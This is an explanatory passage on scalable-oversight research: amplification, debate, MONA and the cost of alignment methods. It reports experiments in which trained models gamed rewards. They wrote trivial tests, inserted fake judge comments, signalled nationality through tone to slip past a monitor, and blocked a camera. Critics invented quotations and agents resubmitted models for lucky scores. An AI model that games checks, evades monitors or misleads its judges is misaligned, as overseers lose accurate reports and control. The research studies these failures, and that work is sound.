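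Projection protects only what the chosen examples represent. In a related experiment, examples of helpfulness alone did little to improve factual accuracy, and examples of truthfulness alone left the model worse at following instructions. In the main experiment, the robustness score fell from 77.6 to 69.7, almost as far as without projection. The headline figure, an "average gain" that rose from 34.0% to 42.7% in a longer version of the training, combines safety and ability, so it does not measure the tax.

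The tax thus depends heavily on the method, and researchers have become better at reducing it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the remedies available at the time still left a slight loss.

### Automated researchers as a two-sided test

The largest comparison so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents invented training methods and tested them against ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. To do well, a method had to reduce the failure and keep the model's general abilities.

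Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and saw its scores. For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, the method has closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or half, of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. An evaluator also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

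Anthropic's summary reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with relevant experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods. They contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed them on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. However, Claude's method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The humans also couldn't see results and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

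Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, but the full report shows that instruction following got worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator passed these methods because its tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but drops in all ten probably reflect a real decline. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary safety fine-tuning also hurt instruction following.

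In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released model, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through extensive RL on other tasks.

### What can spoil a comparison

Cheating inflates the original method's score, so an alternative that doesn't cheat can look worse than it is. In Kouremetis's tests, cheating raised the average pass rate from 26.1% to 41.5%. An alternative that passed 30% of the tasks without cheating would seem 11.5 points worse than the original method, when it would actually be 3.9 points better. The comparison has to use true performance, measured separately from the reward.

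Safer alternatives can also be overrated. Hubinger pointed out that a model trained for human approval may produce ideas that are convincing but useless. If people take a long time to find this out, the method will look more competitive than it is.

The choice of baseline can even change the sign of the tax. Huang and colleagues' model with long refusals was 7 points less accurate than the reasoning model, but 15.5 points more accurate than the model before reasoning training. The number of attempts also matters. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A researcher who tries many versions of a favoured method and only one version of its rival also gives the favoured method more chances at a lucky score,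 perhaps without noticing.

Experiments on small models are cheap, but they can overstate or understate how competitive a method is at larger scale. Askell and colleagues found a loss in programming performance on small models and a gain on large ones. Sun and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, and most of Chen and colleagues' target models were smaller than that. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task, but the gains disappeared in production.

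The hardest thing to measure is whether the counterpart is safer. The safety tests in Chen and colleagues' study had an average of about 200 examples each. If a model passes all 200, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples). At a million requests a day, that would be 15,000 failures. Some of the failures that worry researchers most, such as an attempt to sabotage the developer, might do great damage even if they happened once, and a model that recognises the test may not show them.

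## Can AI assistants keep the overseer ahead of the learner?

In March 2017 Christiano worked out in detail how trained agents could help an overseer judge learners that the overseer could not judge alone. He called the goal benign model-free RL, and the scheme was the first full counterpart to RL in his agenda. Roughly, an agent is benign if it never works against the people it serves, though it may make mistakes.

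### Christiano's scheme

With party planning as the task, the scheme goes like this:

1. A host judges party plans, and developers use the judgements as rewards to train an agent. The agent plans less well than the host would, but much faster.
2. The host now takes an hour to judge each plan and consults copies of the agent thousands of times during that hour. One copy adds up the costs, another checks the venue's rules, and so on. With these assistants the host is slow, but a better judge than before.
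3. Developers train a new agent on the rewards that the assisted host gives. It is as fast as the first agent and more capable.
4. Copies of the new agent become the host's assistants, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano used "amplification" to mean giving an overseer extra time and many copies of the current agent as assistants. The overseer may score a whole plan or each step. ALBA, which he described in a separate essay, is one implementation of the scheme.

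He made two claims about the resulting series of agents but had formalised neither. One is that every agent in the series is benign. The host starts out benign, so the later agents will be too if training turns a benign overseer into a benign agent and amplification turns a benign agent into a benign overseer. This requires rewards that capture what the overseer wants. It also requires robustness, meaning that the agent stays benign in situations unlike those it met in training, even if it becomes incompetent there.

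The other claim is that the last agent is as capable as the best that RL can produce. Christiano needed three assumptions for it:

- Amplification can get past every level of ability below the maximum.
- More capable assistants never make the overseer less capable.
- Training produces an agent at least as capable as the overseer, or as capable as RL allows if that is less.

If the agents stopped improving at some level below what RL can reach, then by the first assumption, some agent just short of that level would raise its overseer above that level. The overseer would then train an agent that was also above it, so the series can't have stopped there. Christiano admitted that the argument relies on a leaky abstraction of "capabilities". An agent can be good at menus and hopeless at budgets, and it is not obvious what "above" means for such an agent.

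He thought this basic strategy had perhaps as high as a 50% chance of eventually working for state-of-the-art model-free RL. His largest technical worry was robustness. The scheme also covers only the parts of a system that learn by model-free RL, and he expected systems that plan extensively with a model of the world to be an obstacle.

### What the help costs

An overseer with thousands of assistants is expensive, so the scheme is competitive only if developers rarely consult it. Christiano estimated the overhead as

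overhead = a + b × c

where a is the extra training needed to learn the reward and make the agent robust, b is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent, and c is how many times more a call to the overseer costs. He said he would be happy with

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 10% + 10% = 20%

Here the overseer judges one attempt in 10,000. If it had to judge one in 100, the second term would be 1% × 1,000 = 1,000%, and oversight alone would take ten times as many resources as the original training.

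A reward model is the obvious way to keep b small, since it needs only a few of the overseer's judgements. But it may miss problems that the overseer would catch. Developers can correct some of these errors by consulting the overseer more often, so a lower overhead may mean more reward hacking.

Training a long series of agents might seem to multiply the cost again. It need not, if the early agents are much cheaper to train. When each agent costs 20% as much as the next one, the whole series costs

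1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

times as much as the last agent, an overhead of 25%. Developers can also start each agent from the parameters of the one before. At the extreme there is only one agent, which keeps learning while its own copies help to judge it. Christiano thought this version the most practical, but it carries a risk of its own. An agent that manipulates the reward could end up with a reward that favours manipulation. He suggested that the overseer should sometimes work without the agent, or consult an older copy.

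### Two versions from 2018

The first experiments replaced RL with imitation. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a model to predict the answers an overseer would give with help from several copies of the model. Training a fast model to reproduce a slower system's output is called distillation, and Hubinger calls this combination of an assisted overseer and distillation imitative amplification.

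One of their five tasks uses a table that says, for each of 64 items, which item comes next. The model must find the item that is, say, 40 steps after a given one. The overseer can look up only a single step, so it splits the question in two. It asks the model where the first 20 steps lead, then where the next 20 lead from there, and gives the second result as its answer. At first the model answers at random, but it soon learns to answer for two or three steps. The overseer can then answer correctly for four or five steps, and the model learns from those answers. By the end, the model answers the full question without splitting it.

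The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing the assisted answers took about as much computation as learning from them. Each assisted answer required three to ten calls to the model and to a predictor of the overseer's responses, but the researchers used each answer about ten times in training. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

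These were toy problems, and a short program played the part of the human. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

Recursive reward modelling keeps RL and uses the assistants only for judging. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person working alone would have to read each novel to reward it. So developers first train simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow the characters and assess the prose, and the person judges the novel with their help. The simpler agents learn from human feedback in the same way.

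The approach works only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues think this is true for many tasks, but not for yes-or-no questions unless the agent must also explain its answer, because checking a bare answer can be as hard as finding it. The assistants must also cover every aspect of the result that matters. For example, if nobody checks whether a novel is original, the next agent can get a high reward for an imitation.

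### Debate and what it can guarantee

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. A proposer gives an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge weaker than both decides who wins. Training rewards each side for winning.

Suppose the proposer's plan for a street festival is too long for the host to check. The critic objects that it breaks the fire rules. The proposer replies that there are four exits, and the critic answers that one of them is behind the stage. The host then only has to look at the map. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so honest answers win.

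The 2018 theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that if a task takes T steps, an honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. One debater writes out all the steps, the other points to one it thinks is wrong, and a person checks that step. The judge can also question separate copies of a debater, which makes it harder for the debater to keep up a lie.

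An extended version of the result allows for variation in human judgements. For example, a proposer reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn might leave out one study and estimate that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, several people look at that study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small shifts in such shares. The honest side wins at least three fifths of the time, and repeating the debate makes the outcome more reliable.

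The guarantee requires that the proposer can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time, and that both debaters predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are systematically wrong about some questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of the debate a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that a complex task may need very little human judgement.

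### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. In recursive debate, the proposer instead splits a claim into a few smaller claims, the critic picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. This takes less work, but it allows a kind of cheating called obfuscated arguments.

In one example, a dishonest proposer claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. If only one is false, a critic who picks at random has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing it, and a 1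 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly in three such rounds. The proposer therefore nearly always wins, even though both debaters know the number is not prime. This problem had turned up in experiments with debate before it was described in theory.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the critic estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The proposer then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The proposer is rewarded only if it gets the direction right, and the reward grows with the size of the error. In the example, the critic gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Whichever range the proposer picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1, and after another such round by 0.01, so the proposer gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

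This protects against bad arguments, but an honest proposer also has to be able to win. It needs subclaims that it can actually answer, and an argument that is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument that fails if any one of 100 subclaims is false has ρ = 100. One that rests on a comfortable majority of the evidence has a low ρ.

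If both conditions hold often enough and training reaches the right equilibrium, the proposer answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now the error that developers are willing to accept. The requirement is strict, because each condition may fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, a guarantee of 95% accuracy requires each condition to fail on no more than about one question in 400,000. Debate might well work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem was corrected in July 2026 because its original definition of stability was wrong.

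*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. The critic may either challenge a subclaim or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. If the proposer says that 66 do but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, so a critic who checks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a misreported one. If the proposer says that 50 do, a single misreported paper could overturn the result, and the critic can object on those grounds.

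Honesty is now each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 version's held only on average. The number of debates needed depends on ρ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so about 3,000 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean looking at 99⁵ claims, or 9.5 billion. Debate greatly reduces that work, but 3,000 human judgements on one answer would still be far too many for routine training.

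Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns verdicts. Such protocols therefore save no work on some honest arguments. In a long proof where every step is essential, splitting the proof in half gives ρ = 2, and it takes log₂ T rounds to get down to single steps. The total work is then 2^(log₂ T) = T, the same as reading the whole proof.

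### What happens when developers train with debate

In the most informative experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). RLAIF is RL from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. With debate, the same policy also learned to play a critic, which wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and the proposer and critic were each rewarded with their share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither method used the correct answers, which the researchers kept for measuring true performance. For comparison, they also ran ordinary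 RL with a reward for each correct answer.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the correct answers. The 2-point difference is small and rests on three baseline runs and four debate runs. Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's answers shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held up.

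Whether debate carries an alignment tax here depends on the method it is compared with. It scores 2.6 points lower than RL trained on known correct answers, but developers who have those answers don't need debate. For other tasks, the realistic alternative is an AI judge alone, and debate scores higher than that, so the tax on ability is negative. Debate did take more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

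The critics were less honest than the theory calls for. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate because their long arguments convinced the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate leads the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was rewarded for winning.

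With a much weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply restored accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. That result is reassuring, but the test was fairly mild, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

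Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the proposer became more accurate while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems and a model that could already solve most of them. Both results show that debate can improve the proposer, but they conflict on whether it reduces or worsens reward hacking. An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), measured the judge's accuracy instead and found that it rose by 4 percentage points after debate training.

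### Do debates help the judge?

Training with debate can work only if debates lead judges to better verdicts, which researchers can test without training a model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical subjects before human judges. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

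There were only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not much better than chance. Rewards based on these judgments would be very noisy. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. The comparison with a single model also makes debate look better than it should, because the single model had to argue for the false answer half the time.

AI judges started with more knowledge and improved less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop.

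*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why AI judges differ. The study used programming and logic problems and let both sides argue for what they believed, which makes the baseline fairer. The judges' scores gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. Debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With five pairs, this is only a plausible hypothesis.

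Most of the gain came from judges who stopped approving wrong answers, a mistake that teaches a policy to cheat. Further rounds of argument added no measurable gain, so a developer could get most of the benefit at this stage from a single critique, which takes far fewer resources than a full debate.

A good critic is not enough if its critiques don't sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the correct verdicts. It learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

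### Do errors build up over the rounds?

In Christiano's scheme each agent helps train the next, so a fault in one may spread to all its successors. He noted that the probability of a bad agent might grow exponentially along the series. Leike and colleagues listed the same problem as an important open question.

The risk of harmful advice grows with the number of consultations. If an assistant gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the overseer consults it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, so the overseer has to be able to cope with some bad advice.

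One reply is that each round could also remove errors. If the overseer asks three assistants and goes with the majority, and their mistakes are independent, a harmful answer gets through only about 3 times in a million. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 consultations falls to 0.3%, using three times the resources. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. Leike and colleagues suggest using varied agents and training some of them to look for errors.

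Distillation may also pass on faults that no vote would reveal, through subliminal learning. This mostly requires the teacher and student to share a starting model, a condition created by starting each agent from the previous one to reduce the training needed. The danger is clearer in the imitation version, where the agent copies whole answers, than in RL, where the overseer passes on only a score.

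Nobody has settled this by experiment. Kenton and colleagues kept the same judge throughout, so they tested only one round of a stronger model learning from a weaker one. The 2018 experiments built up ability over many steps, but they used problems with exact answers and replaced the human with a program that made no mistakes.

### Tasks that do not split into parts

Some tasks may not divide into parts that can be delegated. A person planning a wedding can delegate the catering and the music, but a good joke for the best man's speech may have to come to one person all at once.

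Christiano and colleagues replied that dividing a task among agents can be very inefficient and still be useful. If ten agents together do only 10% better than one, the next agent has something to learn from. The agents can work one after another and have no office politics, and human organisations outperform individuals in many fields even without these advantages. The trained agent can also solve the problem in its own way, because the division is only used to produce the training signal. Recursive reward modelling only requires that the work of judging can be divided. Several assistants can help decide whether a joke is funny, offensive or stolen, even if none of them could have written it.

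These replies make it likely that assistants help with many tasks. The claim that the scheme can match the best RL is harder to support, because it requires amplification to work at every level of ability. If extra copies stop helping at some level, the overseer stops improving, so the agents do too, while ordinary RL may keep improving. The scheme would then be safe but uncompetitive on the tasks where this happens.

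## Can reinforcement learning be kept to plans that people understand?

AI assistants let an overseer judge more plans, but a capable learner may still find plans that neither the overseer nor the assistants can follow. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed changing the training instead of strengthening the overseer, so that the learner gains nothing from the parts of a plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

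Ordinary RL credited the feedback form that asked only about the cake with the high ratings guests gave a month later. If the form's credit had depended only on what the host thought of it that day, it would have received no more credit than a normal form, and the agent would have had no reason to learn to write it, even if the host hadn't spotted the trick.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) called the method myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Myopic optimisation means training each action only on its immediate reward. Non-myopic approval is the overseer's forecast, made when the agent acts, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

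Christiano described agents guided by approval in 2014. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), one of the MONA researchers said that the ideas were not new and that the team had worked out how to apply them to agents based on language models.

### How MONA changes the credit

Ordinary RL credits an action at step t with r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …, as described earlier. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the approval, A_t, so the credit is

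r_t + A_t

The overseer must set the approval A_t without seeing the outcome. This is fairly simple to implement. Developers split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply a standard RL algorithm to those steps.

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program, which is scored on those same tests. Any correct set of tests earns 1.0, whether it is thorough or trivial. Thorough tests catch some of the program's mistakes, so the program earns only 0.6. Trivial tests catch nothing, and the program earns 1.0. The overseer thinks thorough tests will be more useful and gives them an approval of 0.5, against 0 for trivial ones. With γ = 1, the credit for writing the tests is:

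| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credit under ordinary RL (tests + program) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Credit under MONA (tests + approval) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Ordinary RL therefore trains the agent to write trivial tests, and MONA trains it to write thorough ones.

Developers could instead add the approval to the reward in ordinary RL. In this example that would barely be enough, since thorough tests would win by 2.1 to 2.0. If the approval were 0.3, trivial tests would win again, by 2.0 to 1.9, while MONA would still favour thorough tests by 1.3 to 1.0. A small preference for the better action is enough under MONA, but under ordinary RL the approval has to outweigh everything the hack will earn later. The overseer doesn't know that amount, and it may be large in a long task.

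Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about what the agent has an incentive to control. They represent each method as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's credit. Under ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the current reward and approval count, so the paths stop there. For example, an agent writing tests has an incentive to influence whoever rates the tests, but not the program's later score.

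The theorem doesn't rule out bad behaviour. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. It may also pursue a long-term goal that it picked up in another part of its training, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so.

Another result applies when the approval is an expert's accurate estimate of how well things would go if the expert took over after this step. An agent that MONA trains perfectly then scores at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. This is because at every step it picks the action that would be best if the expert carried on from there, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options. An agent trained to copy the expert can at best match the expert, so MONA can go beyond imitation, although the result doesn't establish by how much.

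### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks they designed to make multi-step reward hacking likely. Both methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in how far back training passed those rewards to earlier steps.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

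After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it mostly wrote programs that always gave the same answer. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA led to lower measured reward but better true performance, which the researchers measured with thorough tests kept out of training.

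Filan asked why MONA didn't lead to trivial tests too, since these are also correct. Lindner replied that if the rater had looked only at correctness, training would have favoured neither trivial nor broader tests, and the model would probably have kept writing the kind it started with. He thought the rater had given somewhat higher scores to broader tests, although nobody had told it to. The team didn't run an experiment to settle this. If he is right, part of the success came from the rater using better judgement than its instructions required. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human would also find ten identical tests odd.

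The second task was to decide on loan applications. Gemini first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The applications were artificial. Nationality (Welsh or English) predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

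Ordinary RL produced a model that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. Changing only the nationality on each application made its score fall sharply. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

Baker and colleagues found that a penalty can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The loan experiment suggests that this can happen without a penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Ordinary RL still taught it to convey nationality through tone, probably because Gemini tended to avoid the subject before this training.

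The third task used a simple simulated world, with no language model. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid containing two boxes and gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. It is supposed to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. To provide the approval, the researchers separately trained a well-behaved agent. The approval measured how much reward that agent would expect to get from each position. The well-behaved agent wouldn't take advantage of a blocked camera, so blocking the camera brought no extra approval.

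The researchers varied how many steps ahead they trained agents to optimize, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary RL). Agents trained with a short horizon pushed in one box, while those with a long horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with the shortest horizons often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this without bringing back the cheating. Lindner put the working range at roughly 5 to 15 steps.

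Another run started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped this behavior. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91. Similarly, the first step of a multi-step hack may happen to look good immediately, so Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon prevents all such hacks. They argued that an agent finding a hack by chance is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for one.

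These experiments show that the mechanism works, but they don't show much about how well MONA would do in practice. Lindner acknowledged that nobody would build a coding agent this way. The team had started with more realistic tasks, but the language models they had at the time explored too poorly for RL over many steps to work. The team also tested an auction in which they expected ordinary RL to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried colluding but never settled on it, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

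### Where the approval comes from

Multi-step hacking can return if approval depends on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications by having a fixed copy of Gemini make a decision from each summary and using the result as the summary's approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy, and the final decisions depended on nationality again.

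They describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. For a party plan, they would be:

1. The host judges whether the step would help if the host had to finish the plan alone.
2. The host predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. A better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction.
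4. The host finishes the plan in a realistic simulation, and the result determines the approval.
5. The agent finishes the plan in the simulation.
6. The agent finishes the plan in the real world, which is ordinary RL again.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often recognise a good step without being able to finish the plan. The third option may already be risky. Traders in a prediction market on the loan task could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning how the model would get it.

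The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection to myopic training in 2020. He argued that an overseer judges an action by imagining the future it leads to, so an agent may learn to take actions that lead to futures the overseer misjudges. Lindner agreed that an agent that was perfect at earning approval might do this. But he thought training was unlikely to produce one, because the early steps towards a hack usually look odd or pointless and so earn less approval than a sensible step.

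In the interview, Filan worked out that the objection applies when the overseer can predict that a step will lead to a high score but can't predict the trick behind it. For example, the agent might propose hiring a promoter whose fee depends on the guests' ratings. The host rightly expects high ratings and approves, without realising that the promoter will bribe the guests. An overseer who didn't foresee the high score would give the step no extra approval, and one who also foresaw the trick would disapprove. Lindner thought cases like the promoter's were uncommon, but had no general method for avoiding them.

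Approval also takes a lot of work, since a task with 100 steps needs 100 forecasts instead of one final verdict. Lindner thought this would probably outweigh any work saved elsewhere, although MONA sometimes needed less data because the agent found good first steps sooner. One way to reduce the work is to train a model to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the grid world in March 2026. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions.

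| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they don't independently confirm the original result. The last row is the best of Heath's own runs with learned approval. That agent never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful either, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most of the settings only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to cheat, so the experiment leaves open whether a learned overseer can make MONA competitive.

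The kind of error in the approval probably matters more than the amount. Lindner called random errors fairly harmless because they rarely favour a complicated hack. But a learned overseer could have a consistent bias that sometimes rewards preparing for such a hack. He expected these biases to be rare but considered the question open.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding outcomes

MONA is part of a longer-running debate about whether to reward a model for its steps (process supervision) or for its final result (outcome supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two on school mathematics. Both led to about the same share of correct final answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But getting the reasoning right as well required process supervision or a reward model that imitated it.

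*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step-by-step ratings on harder problems. Its reward models were trained to pick the best of many attempted solutions. A model trained on human ratings of about 800,000 individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The reward models only chose among finished solutions, so this comparison is weak evidence about what happens when RL optimises a policy against them.

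The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step rewards in large-scale RL but abandoned them, for three reasons given in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, using a model to judge the steps invites reward hacking, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers, which programs could check for much of the mathematics and code it trained on.

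These objections apply to MONA to different degrees. The work of an agent that uses tools or sends messages divides into steps more naturally than a chain of reasoning does. But somebody still has to judge each step, and the agent can learn to fool the judge within a step. DeepSeek also had reliable outcomes to reward for much of its training, whereas MONA is meant for tasks where developers don't have them.

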